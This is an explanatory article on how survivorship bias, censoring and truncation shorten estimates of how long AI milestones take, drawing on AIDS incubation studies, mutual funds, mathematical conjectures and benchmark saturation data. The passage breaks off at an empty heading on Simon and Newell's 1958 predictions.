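# Unmet and abandoned AI goals: survivorship bias in estimates of how long AI milestones take

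## What is a milestone base rate, and which goals does it leave out?

A milestone base rate is an estimate of how often, or how fast, researchers achieve goals in artificial intelligence (AI), worked out from the record of past goals. Forecasters turn to it when they want a date for something nobody has yet built. The usual candidate is human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI): software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person can. The procedure is to list past achievements, measure the years each one took from the time somebody set it as a goal, and use the average as a starting estimate for the goal still open. Two typical entries:

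- Chess: Claude Shannon described how a computer could play in 1950, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, 47 years later.
- Go: Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, 48 years later.

Based on these two alone, a new goal in AI would take a little under half a century. Human-level AI was already a goal at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually considered the founding of the field, so the average would have put AGI in 2003 or 2004, which has passed. A forecaster can avoid this problem by converting the average into a probability per year, which still gives an estimate when a goal is overdue.

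Davidson (2021) did this at length for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Davidson asked what chance of AGI would be reasonable for somebody who knew how much effort had gone into AI since 1956, and that the effort had not yet succeeded, but nothing about how close it had come. The report uses four reference classes, meaning groups of past cases that resemble the one at hand. Davidson considered the most informative class to be ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. This class had 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years.

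Davidson's supplement on that class, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, gives the examples and a mean of 78 years. It says a "naive conclusion" would be that AGI might take about as long, which suggests a first-trial probability (the chance of success in the first year of effort) of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50. Davidson does not settle on this range, partly because the supplement's examples were picked for having succeeded and leave out many failed efforts. To account for that problem alone, Davidson divided the conservative estimate by three, arriving at 1 in 300. In the main report's calculations, a first-trial probability of 1 in 100 gives an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036, and 1 in 300 gives 4.2%. The allowance for missing failures therefore roughly halves the chance of AGI by 2036, but dividing by three was a judgement and was not based on a count of failed efforts.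 Epoch AI's guide to the report, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), also stresses how much the conclusions depend on the choice of reference classes.

### The terms, with five invented goals

Suppose that researchers have posed five goals, and that by 2026 they have met three of them.

| Goal | Posing date | Achieved | Duration, or age in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1960 | 1990 | 30 years |
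| B | 1980 | 2000 | 20 years |
| C | 2000 | 2010 | 10 years |
| D | 1966 | open | 60 years so far |
| E | 1986 | open | 40 years so far |

The *posing date* is the date from which a goal counts as stated and pursued, and the *duration* is the number of years from then until it is achieved. Only A, B and C have durations, which average 20 years.

Posing dates are harder to settle than the table suggests. The Dartmouth proposal's aim of making machines "use language, form abstractions and concepts" is a fair statement of the goal of AGI. But the clock could also start in 1963, when, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec (cited in Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*), John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Davidson tried start dates much further apart. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, a start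 in 1650 gives a 3.3% chance of AGI by 2036, and a start in 2000 gives 12%. Start dates are also hard to settle for goals that have been met. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that collects such histories, measures how long machines took to get from beginner level to superhuman level, and finds around 50 years for chess but only a little over 30 for Go. Starting the clock at beginner-level play instead of at the first program therefore shortens Go's duration by more than a decade. Several of Davidson's examples have no real posing date. One runs from the first commercial steam engine in 1712 to 1860, when steam supplied 80% of American power, but nobody in 1712 had set out to reach that share. Choosing a late finish date lengthens a duration, so these errors can push the average up as well as down.

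*Exposure* is how long each goal was open for researchers to achieve, added up over all the goals. In the table it comes to 30 + 20 + 10 + 60 + 40 = 160 goal-years. It matters because researchers have had little chance to achieve a goal that has been open for only two years. Age also matters for *benchmarks*, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) modelled which benchmarks had become saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too close together for the test to separate them. The two most consistent predictors were a benchmark's age and the size of its test set.

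The *hazard* is the chance per year that a goal still open is achieved. It can change as the goal ages. All five goals were open going into their tenth year and researchers met one, so the estimated hazard at that age is 1/5. It is 1/4 at year 20 and 1/3 at year 30. The estimate is zero at every other age, which is implausible, because five goals are too few to estimate a separate hazard for each year. The usual remedy is to assume a constant hazard and divide achievements by exposure, which gives 3/160, or about 1.9% a year.

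The *survival function* gives the share of goals still unmet a given number of years after they were posed. It follows from the hazards. A goal is still open at year 30 only if it got past years 10, 20 and 30 unmet, so the share still open is 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 2/5, as the table also shows.

Any of these summaries can serve as a *base rate*. Forecasters can use a base rate to set a *prior*, the probability they give an outcome before weighing evidence specific to it. Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's own summary, describes the prior as a starting point that closer study can move up or down. With a hazard of 1.9% a year, the prior chance that researchers will meet a sixth goal within twenty years of posing it is about 32%. Somebody who knew only of A, B and C would divide three achievements by 60 goal-years, get 5% a year, and put the chance at 64%.

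### Censoring and truncation

Goals D and E are *right-censored*. The list includes their ages, so we know that their durations exceed 60 and 40 years, but not by how much. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) provides a real list of this type. It collected 52 benchmarks and found that models had reached 80% accuracy on 27 of them but not on the other 25. Models may have since reached 80% on many of the 25, but at the time each was right-censored because it was still unmet and had a release year from which to count its age.

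Removing D and E from the table leaves *right-truncated* data. The table then includes only goals that researchers met before today, and a reader can't tell that other goals existed. The survival function now drops to zero at year 30, as if researchers had met every AI goal within three decades.

The same problem arises early in an epidemic. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, take the case of people who fell ill with COVID-19 and had died by 5 April 2020. Somebody whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in that sample only by dying within 16 days, and somebody who fell ill on 31 March only by dying within five. The sample therefore makes the disease look quicker than it is. It also makes it look as if the disease were speeding up, because the later cases have shorter times by construction. A list of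 met AI goals has the same defect. A goal posed in 2016 can appear on it in 2026 only with a duration of ten years or less, while one posed in 1960 can appear with a duration of sixty. Newer goals would seem to fall faster even if nothing about the difficulty of AI had changed. (Progress may really have sped up, but a list of this kind is poor evidence for it.)

Truncation loses more information than censoring does. Seaman and colleagues show that a truncated sample provides information only about the ratio F(t)/F(τ), where F(t) is the true share of cases that finish within t years and τ is the longest time the sample could contain. Suppose every goal is met within τ years, so that F(τ) is 1. Multiplying F by 0.001 throughout, so that only one goal in a thousand is met within τ years, would change neither the ratio nor the expected sample. Nobody can therefore work out from durations alone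 what share of goals takes longer than τ. Fitting a curve helps little, because many curves that agree up to τ disagree beyond it. Censoring loses less, because the data run out only after the age at which observation stopped. In the invented example, the full table shows that two goals in five were open at year 30, but a reader of the truncated table cannot tell whether the compiler left out two open goals, two hundred or none.

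### The survivorship argument

Mutual funds are the best-known case of an average that includes only survivors. Investment companies close funds or merge them into others, and some databases then drop their records. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) describes one commercial product that reported returns since 1976, but only for funds still in existence. The paper uses a fuller record of 2,071 American share funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 1,346 were still operating at the end and 725 had vanished. The vanished funds had underperformed the survivors by about 4% a year. Leaving them out raised average annual performance by 0.07% in one-year samples and by about 1% in samples longer than 15 years, because more of the weak funds had time to drop out. *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1996) had already dealt with the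 problem by tracking every fund that existed at the end of 1976, whatever happened to it afterwards.

Applied to AI milestones, the argument runs:

1. A list of past achievements contains a goal only if researchers have met it by now.
2. Among goals posed at the same time, the ones met by now are the ones with the shortest durations.
3. Some goals, posed as long ago as those on the list, remain unmet.
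4. The goal to be forecast belongs with all the goals that researchers have posed, and not specially with those they have met.
5. Therefore the average duration on the list is too short, and a starting estimate based on it is too early.

Premise 1 describes how the list came about, and premise 2 is true by arithmetic. This case is simpler than that of the funds, where the bias depends on weak funds closing more often, because here the selection acts directly on the quantity being averaged. The conclusion does assume that goals posed at different times are about equally hard. If the goals of the 1960s were much harder than those of the 2010s, a list of achievements could over-represent the slow old goals, because they have had the most time to be achieved.

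Premise 3 is a factual claim, and establishing it requires actual examples of unmet goals. A defender of the milestone average has the most to say about Premise 4. Davidson's supplement gives two reasons for thinking AGI is more like the successes than the failures: a research field would not have kept up the effort for decades if the goal had no chance of success, and most experts think AGI is feasible. Both reasons carry some weight, but sustained effort only distinguishes AGI from goals that researchers gave up, not from those they have pursued for just as long without success. Davidson therefore treated the two reasons as a partial answer and still made the threefold cut.

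An experiment in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* suggests that forecasters would find it hard to correct for survivorship bias just by bearing it in mind. Participants saw examples of successful firms whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, and then bet on a new firm. Those who had seen the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a firm founded by a dropout, even though participants acknowledged that the examples were biased.

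AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes a separate selection effect, in which people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field. This would distort a survey of experts' predictions even if the record of goals were complete.

### Which goals are missing

Some missing goals are still being worked on, such as a robot that can do general housework. A goal with no achievement date has no duration to average, so the calculation leaves it out however old it gets.

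Other goals have no agreed criterion for success. Researchers have tested machines for common sense in many ways, and have often replaced a test once machines passed it. Someone compiling a list of milestones could find several dates for when machines achieved robust commonsense reasoning, or none, depending on the test, and may well leave it off the list.

A goal can also have a deadline that has not yet arrived. RoboCup, an international robotics competition, aims for a team of robots that can beat the human world champions at football by 2050. That goal is not yet a success or a failure, but it is already accumulating years of exposure, meaning years in which it could have been met.

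The last group is goals whose programme ended, such as those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state-backed effort of the 1980s and early 1990s to build computers for logical reasoning. These goals are the easiest to overlook because no one is left to report on progress. Adding them back to the base rate is also harder than for any other group, because a goal may or may not stay open after its funding ends, which makes it unclear how many years of exposure to count.

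## How far does counting only met goals shorten the apparent time?

The size of the bias depends on how hard the goals are and how long they have been open. In the simplest case, researchers posed all the goals *a* years ago, and every goal has the same constant hazard *h*.

If the hazard is 1% a year, 99% of the goals are still open after one year, 99% of those are still open after two, and so on. After a years the share still open is close to exp(−ha), where exp is the exponential function, so the share met is 1 − exp(−ha). The true mean duration, counting every goal however long it ends up taking, is 1/h, which is 100 years for a hazard of 1%. The met goals alone have a shorter mean:

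mean duration among met goals = 1/h − a·exp(−ha) / (1 − exp(−ha))

The last part is the share of goals unmet divided by the share met, which is the number of unmet goals per met goal. The observed mean is shorter than the true mean by this ratio times the age of the goals. If researchers posed the goals 70 years ago and have met half of them, the ratio is one and the observed mean is 70 years too short.

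The formula comes from writing the true mean as an average of the mean durations of met and unmet goals, weighted by their shares. Under a constant hazard, a goal that is still open after a years is no closer to being met than a new one, so its expected total duration is a + 1/h. Using that as the mean for unmet goals and solving for the mean among met goals gives the expression above. Komori and Hirose use the same expression, in different notation, in *Parameter Estimation Based on Grouped or Continuous Data for Truncated Exponential Distributions* for manufactured products, where only units that have already failed are on record.

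### Goals posed seventy years ago

Seventy years is roughly the time since the Dartmouth workshop. For goals of that age, the formula gives:

| True mean duration | Share met after 70 years | Mean duration among met goals |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 90% | 22.5 years |
| 100 years | 50% | 31.0 years |
| 300 years | 21% | 33.6 years |
| 1,000 years | 7% | 34.6 years |
| 10,000 years | 0.7% | 35.0 years |

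The last column changes little after the second row. Raising the true mean from 100 years to 1,000 raises the observed mean by less than four years. Under a constant hazard, the expected observed mean approaches 35 years, half the window, but cannot exceed it. When the hazard is very low, researchers meet so few goals that the supply of open ones barely shrinks. They meet about as many in the seventh decade as in the first, so the durations are spread about evenly between 0 and 70 years. The observed mean then mostly reflects how long ago the field started and hardly distinguishes hard goals from nearly hopeless ones.

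The middle column does separate them. It falls from 50% to 7% over the same range, then keeps falling in proportion to the hazard.

The share met also determines how large a correction the average needs. Under a constant hazard, the ratio of the true mean to the observed mean depends only on the share met, whatever the length of the window. If researchers have met 90% of the goals, the true mean is 1.3 times the observed one. If they have met half, it is 3.3 times as long, and if they have met a tenth, 19 times. Davidson's division by three would therefore be about right if researchers had met slightly more than half of the goals. (This is only a rough guide, because Davidson's examples had very different ages.)

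Real lists are short, which makes the average even less useful. Within a 70-year window, the durations of individual met goals have a standard deviation of about 20 years, so the average of 20 met goals has a standard error of about 4.5 years. That is larger than the difference between the averages we would expect with a true mean of 100 years and with one of 1,000. We would need around 120 met goals for that difference to be twice the standard error. Counting how many goals were met distinguishes the two cases much better. Out of 20 goals posed 70 years ago, we should expect researchers to have met about ten if the true mean is 100 years, and one or two if it is 1,000.

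### When the durations give no estimate

Somebody with only a list of met goals could try to estimate the hazard by working backwards through the formula from the observed mean. Deemer and Votaw (1955), in *Estimation of Parameters of Truncated or Censored Exponential Distributions*, worked out how to do this for problems in bombing accuracy and product-lifetime testing. A best-fitting hazard exists only if the observed mean is below half the window. Otherwise, the fit keeps improving as the hazard approaches zero, and a hazard of zero would mean that nobody ever meets a goal.

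This happens fairly often. With a true mean of 100 years and ten met goals, about one list in four would average 35 years or more by chance. In simulations by Komori and Hirose, 22% to 25% of samples with ten observations gave no estimate, as did 7% to 8% of samples with 40. Suich and Rutemiller (1982) found that when truncation is severe, the best-fitting failure rate is often zero even in large samples.

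Komori and Hirose extend the condition to items with different starting dates, such as AI goals. The observed mean must be below half the *average* window. By 2026, chess and Go had been goals for 76 and 58 years, counting from Shannon's paper and Zobrist's program, so half their average window is 33.5 years. They took 47.5 years on average to meet. The best-fitting constant hazard is therefore zero, even though researchers met both goals. Two goals are far too few to show anything except that the method can fail completely on the kind of data forecasters use.

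The correction works better for goals A, B and C from the invented table. Their windows average 46 years and their durations average 20, just under the limit of 23. The best-fitting hazard is about 1.5% a year, which implies a true mean of 65 years. That is much closer than the uncorrected 20 to the full table's 53 years. But the result is fragile, because there would have been no estimate if the three goals had taken an average of three years longer.

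Estimating the number of missing goals has the same problem. Finkelstein, Tucker and Veeh, in *Confidence Intervals for N in the Exponential Order Statistics Problem*, consider a software test that has found ten bugs and ask how many remain. If every bug has the same constant chance of being found, the discovery times give some indication, since a slowing rate of discovery suggests that few are left. With met goals in place of bugs, ten durations averaging 31 years over a 70-year window would imply about 20 goals in all, while an average of 34.6 years would imply nearly 150. The estimated number of unmet goals thus rises from about ten to about 140 when the average changes by less than four years, which is well within the noise for ten goals.

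### Why recent goals seem to fall faster

The formula also puts a number on the false acceleration in truncated lists. Suppose that the true mean is 50 years for every goal, whenever researchers posed it. In 2026 the record would look like this:

| Year posed | Share met by 2026 | Mean duration among met goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 70% | 24.1 years |
| 1986 | 55% | 17.4 years |
| 2006 | 33% | 9.3 years |
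| 2016 | 18% | 4.8 years |

A reader who saw only the last column could easily conclude that researchers now meet goals five times as fast as in the 1960s.

It is fairer to compare batches over the same window, such as the first ten years after the goals were posed. In this example, researchers meet 18% of each year's goals within ten years, so that share shows no trend. If it rose from batch to batch in a real record, that would be evidence that progress had sped up. Calculating the share requires knowing about the unmet goals. With only met goals, one could compare the average time for those that took ten years or less. That average is 4.8 years for every batch here, but the test is weak because even if goals were nearly hopeless, the few met within ten years would take only five years on average.

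*Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991) develops models for more formal tests of whether a characteristic of each case affects its duration when the data are truncated. Seaman and colleagues point out that related methods also work when that characteristic depends on the starting date, so a compiler could in principle use them to test for acceleration.

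The bias is larger when the number of new goals grows each year. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* explains that truncation causes the most bias early in an outbreak, when a large share of the cases are recent. The same would apply to AI if researchers posed more goals each year than the year before. If the number posed each year has long grown at a steady rate g, the mean duration among all met goals is about 1/(h + g). With a true mean of 50 years and a number of new goals that doubles every decade, the mean among met goals is about 11 years.

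Correcting for truncation can make a practical difference. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimated the incubation period of COVID-19 from 65 cases with exposures up to 19 January 2020, when infections were growing exponentially. The mean was 3.49 days without the correction and 4.69 days with it. The estimated chance of an incubation period longer than 14 days rose from 0.06% to 0.75%, so the long tail changed far more than the mean. The tail is what matters when forecasting a goal that has already been open for decades.

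### AIDS incubation times

Most of the methods for truncated data of this type date from the AIDS epidemic. In the 1980s epidemiologists needed to know how long HIV infection took to develop into AIDS. Patients infected through blood transfusions were especially useful, because the date of the transfusion gave the date of infection. But nobody knew how many people transfusions had infected. Researchers learned only of those who had developed AIDS, and then worked back to the transfusion. Someone compiling AI milestones often does much the same, noticing a goal when researchers achieve it and then looking up when it was posed.

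One widely used data set covers 258 adults who had developed AIDS by 30 June 1986. According to *Semiparametric tail-index estimation for randomly right-truncated heavy-tailed data* (2021), its infection times count from 1 April 1978, so it could not include incubation periods longer than about eight years. Published estimates from this period varied widely. In *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*, Medley, Anderson, Cox and colleagues (1987) cite one earlier analysis with a mean of 4.5 years and another with a mean of 15. Their own estimate for people infected between the ages of 5 and 59 was 8.23 years, about as long as the longest incubation period the data set could include.

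Lagakos, Barraj and De Gruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival Data, with Application to AIDS*, dealt with the truncation by running time backwards. The denominator of an ordinary hazard includes goals that nobody has met yet, which are missing from a truncated list. The reverse-time hazard at year 30 is the share of goals with durations of 30 years *or less* that took exactly 30. That denominator contains only met goals, so it can be calculated from a truncated list. Seaman and colleagues describe the method as a reversed version of Kaplan-Meier estimation, the standard way to estimate a survival function from censored data.

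For example, goals A, B and C took 30, 20 and 10 years to meet, and in 2026 they are 66, 46 and 26 years old.

- At 30 years, only A and B count. C is 26 years old and could not be on the list if it had needed 30. One of the two took exactly 30 years, so the reverse-time hazard is 1/2, and the other half of goals took less.
- At 20 years, B and C count, and A drops out because it took longer. One of the two took exactly 20 years, so the reverse-time hazard is again 1/2.
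- Multiplying these together, half of goals took 20 years or less, and a quarter took ten.

In the raw list, those shares would have been two-thirds and one-third. The corrected mean is 22.5 years instead of 20 because the method gives extra weight to A, whose long duration could only have appeared among the older goals. This estimate assumes no particular curve, unlike the best-fitting hazard in the previous calculation.

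This calculation recovers the relative frequency of short and long durations, up to the longest window on the list. There is less evidence towards the end of that range. For example, an estimate of how many goals take more than 50 years can use only goals posed more than 50 years ago. In their COVID-19 example, Seaman and colleagues had 304 deaths but stopped the calculation at 31 days, to keep at least 20 people who had fallen ill early enough to be included.

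### The goals that are never met

Reverse-time estimation still gives no information about how many goals remain unmet. Similarly, in *Inference based on retrospective ascertainment*, Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1989) found that both the total number of people infected and the percentiles of the incubation period were hard to estimate from the transfusion data.

Some goals might never be met, however long researchers tried. Statisticians call the share of such cases the *cure fraction*, after patients whose disease never returns. The cure fraction does not affect the average of a truncated list. If the achievable goals have a true mean of 30 years, those met within 70 years average 22.5 years, whether 10% or 90% of all the goals posed are impossible.

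Fitted curves can give very different estimates of the missing part. In the COVID-19 sample that Seaman and colleagues used, the average time from first symptoms to death was 7.1 days. Fitting a gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times, gave estimates of the true mean from 19 to 36 days, depending on the fitting method. Only 2% of the sample had survived for more than 30 days, but the review's estimates of that share among everybody who would eventually die of the disease ranged from 21% to 88% across the two families of curves it tried. In AIDS research, *Transfusion-associated AIDS cases in Europe* (1991) put the median incubation period in adults at 6.5 to 11 years, depending on the assumed distribution and the last year of diagnosis included.

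Outside information about the starting events helps much more. Seaman and colleagues give the example of an outbreak in which people fall ill on day 0 or day 1, die either the same day or a day later, and enter the data only if they have died by day 1. The data contain 20 people who all fell ill on day 0, half of whom died that day. Taken alone, these cases suggest that half of all patients die on the day they fall ill. But if we know that as many people fell ill on day 1 as on day 0, and none of them are in the data, then same-day deaths are probably rarer than that. In the same way, if researchers posed many goals in some decade and few of them appear among the achievements, that is evidence that the goals were hard.

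*Incubation period of AIDS in San Francisco* (1989) applied this approach to real data. Researchers already knew a lot about when gay men in the city had become infected, so the study could treat the infections and diagnoses as known and work out the incubation period from them. For AI, the counterpart to the infection data is a record of the goals researchers set, including those they have not met.

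Such a record makes the durations useful again. Consider two possibilities for goals posed 70 years ago. In one, every goal has a hazard of 1% a year. In the other, 45% of the goals are impossible and the rest have a true mean duration of 30 years. Researchers would have met about half of the goals in either case, but the average duration of the met goals would be 31 years in the first case and 22.5 in the second, so it can be used to distinguish the cases when the share met cannot. The difference matters for forecasts because most of the goals still open in the second case would never be met.

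### If the hazard changes as a goal ages

All the figures for AI goals so far, apart from the reverse-time estimate, assume a constant hazard. *Smoothing methods to estimate the hazard rate under double truncation* (2021) found that the hazard of developing AIDS, by contrast, rose with time since infection, and that ignoring truncation made the estimated hazard too high.

An AI goal's hazard might rise with age if researchers build on each other's work or if computers improve. It might fall if researchers try the most promising ideas first. The overall hazard for a group of goals of mixed difficulty would also fall, even if each goal had a constant hazard, because researchers meet the easy ones early and the hard ones remain.

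The table shows the mean duration among met goals, again after 70 years, for three hazard patterns. The falling hazard is half as high at age 40 as at age 10, and the rising one is four times as high. Both come from Weibull distributions, which Kalbfleisch and Lawless also used for AIDS.

| Share met after 70 years | Falling hazard | Constant hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 years | 23 years | 36 years |
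| 50% | 19 years | 31 years | 43 years |
| 7% | 23 years | 35 years | 46 years |

The upper limit on the observed mean depends on how the hazard changes with age. For very hard goals, the mean approaches half the window if the hazard is constant, a third with this falling hazard, and two-thirds with the rising one. An average above half the window, such as the one for chess and Go, would therefore be less surprising if the hazard rose with age.

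The pattern also affects how much a forecaster can learn from an average. An average of 23 years would fit equally well a field that has met 90% of its goals at a constant hazard and one that has met 7% at a falling hazard, where the goals still open become less likely to be met each year.

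## What do lists that include unmet goals show?

A forecaster cannot tell from the average duration of met goals how many goals are still open, so they need lists that contain both met and unmet goals. The best lists are *inception cohorts*, in which the compiler chooses the goals when they are posed and then follows all of them. A goal that will take a century is as likely to be included as one that will take a year, because nobody knows yet how long each will take. The mathematician David Hilbert's list of 23 problems is a well-known example. Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026) describes the problems as challenges for the century after 1900.

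Choosing goals in advance removes selection by outcome, but it doesn't make the goals typical. Hilbert did not pick his 23 conjectures at random, and a panel of AI researchers asked for interesting goals will leave out dull ones.

Few lists of AI goals meet this standard. A common second-best option is a list compiled later that includes both met and open goals. Such a list is right-censored instead of right-truncated, which is a large improvement, but it still leaves out forgotten goals.

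### The Kaplan-Meier estimator

In the earlier example with five goals, both open goals were older than the longest duration among the met ones, so every goal counted at every step. Real lists also contain young open goals. Take six new invented goals:

| Goal | Status in 2026 | Duration, or age so far |
|---|---|---|
| F | met | 8 years |
| G | open | 12 years |
| H | met | 20 years |
| I | open | 30 years |
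| J | met | 40 years |
| K | open | 60 years |

Someone who ignored the open goals would conclude that researchers meet every goal within 40 years. Counting those goals as failures would instead imply that half of all goals take longer than 40 years, but nobody can know that about G, which is only 12 years old.

The Kaplan-Meier estimator counts each goal for as long as it has been under observation, and no longer:

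- **8 years:** All six goals were open until this age, and researchers then met F. The share still open falls to 5/6.
- **12 years:** G leaves the count because it is no older than this. Researchers met nothing, so the share stays at 5/6.
- **20 years:** H, I, J and K were still open and under observation. Researchers met H, so 3/4 of them remain, and the share falls to 5/6 × 3/4 = 5/8.
- **30 years:** I leaves the count, and the share doesn't change.
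- **40 years:** Only J and K are left, and researchers met J. The share falls to 5/8 × 1/2 = 5/16, or 31%.

The median duration is 40 years, the point at which the share of goals still open first drops below half. The median for the met goals alone is 20 years. The estimator gives no mean because K is still open and the curve stops at 31%. A mean requires an assumption about what happens after year 40. If the hazard is constant, three achievements in 170 goal-years give a rate of 1.8% a year and a mean of 57 years.

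The method assumes that goals that leave the count are no harder, on average, than goals of the same age that stay in it. That is reasonable for G if it left only because researchers posed it recently, but it would be wrong if they had given up on G because it was going badly. The later steps also depend on very few goals, and the drop from 5/8 to 5/16 comes from comparing just two.

### Mathematical conjectures

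Survivorship bias can also affect forecasts in mathematics. In 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* that there was about a 50% chance of somebody settling P versus NP by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. They based their estimate on the histories of 18 solved problems, and a reader objected that they had left out the unsolved ones.

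Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, repeated the exercise with open problems included. They found usable dates for 144 conjectures from Wikipedia's list, of which 60 had been settled and 84 were still open. The simplest model that fitted the data gave each open conjecture a constant 1% chance per year of being settled, which implies a mean time of 100 years.

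The solved conjectures alone would have made the time to a solution look much shorter. The number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year. With a hazard of 1%, which implies a mean of 100 years for all conjectures, the formula for steadily growing lists gives an expected mean of 1/(0.01 + 0.02), or 33 years, for the solved ones. The gap in the actual data seems to have been smaller. Hisano and Sornette set aside durations under 20 years, where they suspected that many conjectures were missing. Above that, the number of solved conjectures fell by about 2% for each extra year of duration, which would suggest a mean of around 50 years to anyone who didn't know about the open ones. Leaving out open conjectures therefore shortens the apparent time by a factor of between two and three.

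For P versus NP, their estimate was a 41% chance of a solution by 2024, not far below the original 50%. But 41% is the chance that a problem posed in 1971, as P versus NP was, would be solved within 53 years at a constant hazard of 1% a year. By 2012 it had already been open for 41 of those years. Under a constant hazard, that time doesn't make a later solution more likely, so the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was about 11%. (The problem is still open.) In this case, allowing for the time the problem had already been open changed the estimate more than adding the missing conjectures did.

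AI Impacts did a similar study with AI forecasting in mind. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) describes how the group collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was posed and resolved, and updated their statuses in 2020. The group kept the open conjectures as censored cases and applied the Kaplan-Meier estimator. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the result closely. Under that curve, an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved each year, and the mean time to resolution is 169 years.

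Both studies drew on Wikipedia and included open conjectures, yet one mean is 1.7 times the other. Some of the difference may come from the fitting. AI Impacts fitted its curve to the points of the Kaplan-Meier estimate, and Bergal warns that the last hundred years of that estimate contain few data points. AI Impacts had to leave out the final point, at 750 years, because the share still open there was zero, which the spreadsheet function could not handle. Hisano and Sornette also tried three other families of curves but had too few conjectures to tell which was best. A range of 100 to 170 years fairly reflects this evidence.

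There are also biases that no choice of curve would fix. Bergal lists three, all of which arise because people compiled the list from conjectures they remembered:

- An old conjecture may be more likely to be remembered if somebody solved it, which would make the durations look too short.
- A conjecture may become notable because it was especially hard, which would make them look too long.
- Very recent solutions may be easier to remember, which matters only because the rate at which mathematicians pose conjectures has changed.

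I would expect the second to be the largest, and Hisano and Sornette's results point the same way.

They suspected that the list was missing many conjectures that took a few years to a few decades to resolve, because a conjecture tends to become famous only after serious attempts to resolve it have failed. If so, the true hazard for all conjectures is higher than either study found.

Conjectures are useful data because mathematicians agree on what counts as a solution, but they are a weaker guide to broad AI goals. Bergal claims they are relevant only to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble problems in mathematics, and much of the work towards human-level AI is engineering, where money and faster computers help directly. The rate at which open conjectures were solved in the past may no longer hold even for mathematics, because AI is now settling conjectures such as the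 Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026).

### Benchmarks

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, taken from Papers With Code, a public repository of results. Only 1,935 of them, or 51%, had results from three or more dates. Researchers had apparently stopped using the other 1,830 after one or two tries.

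Some of that apparent neglect comes from gaps in the repository. Ott and colleagues checked a sample of papers and estimated that the repository held only about a third of the papers that had set a new best score. They still concluded that many benchmarks really had failed to catch on.

To see how scores developed, they looked at the benchmarks with at least five successive best scores over a year or more. Only 654 qualified. Some benchmarks have several measures, so these gave 1,079 series of scores. About 43% of the series rose steadily, 35% rose early and then flattened, and 22% stayed nearly flat before a sudden jump.

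The 35% of series that are flat could represent unmet, abandoned or met goals, and the scores alone don't show which. A goal is unmet if methods stopped improving, abandoned if researchers lost interest, and met if scores reached the highest level the test allows. A flat series may also improve later, since the 241 series with late jumps would have looked stalled a little earlier. The data end in the early 2020s, so they show how benchmarks behaved before today's models existed.

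*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* uses a smaller and more recent sample of 60 text-based benchmarks, which were between 1 and 114 months old. The researchers collected benchmarks from 61 reports that AI developers released between January 2022 and November 2025, added widely cited ones, and then filtered and supplemented the list. The study calls a benchmark *stagnated* instead of saturated when its top scores are too close to separate but well below the best that anyone could expect.

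In practice, the study measures saturation with an index:

index = exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the standard error of that gap

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. The standard error uses the square root of the number of questions as the sample size, to stop very large tests from dominating. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation (0.7 or above), and 14 of those had very high saturation (0.9 or above).

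The index does not measure whether models can do the task. On a test with 10,000 questions, it is 0.82 if the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 88%. It rises to 0.91 if they score 30% and 28%, even though both models then fail most of the questions. The study acknowledges that high values can occur at low scores, and treats these cases as stagnation that better models might overcome. The count of 29 also depends on the formula. Changing how the formula accounts for test size moved about four-fifths of the benchmarks into another of the study's five bands, although their ranking changed little.

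The share of saturated benchmarks rose only slightly with age, from 43% of those released in the past two years to 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. If unsaturated benchmarks had the same chance of becoming saturated each year, the share would have risen much more, reaching about 75% by year five even if every benchmark in the youngest group had been a full two years old.

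One explanation is that benchmarks differ a lot, with some saturating almost at once and others lasting for years. The study found that benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age. Another explanation is the way benchmarks were selected. A benchmark taken from the developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, and developers have little reason to keep reporting a test that no longer distinguishes between their models. Old saturated benchmarks may therefore have dropped out of the sample, leaving mostly the more durable ones. This survivorship bias would run in the opposite direction from that in a list of achievements, because the missing goals would be ones that had been met.

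Neither study provides a hazard rate that a forecaster could apply to a broad goal, because a benchmark's lifetime depends heavily on how difficult its designers make it. They usually design it so that current models fail but can make measurable progress. The studies do show that researchers neglect a great many of the targets they set, and that a flat record of scores is poor evidence that a goal has failed.

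### Simon and Newell's predictions of 1958

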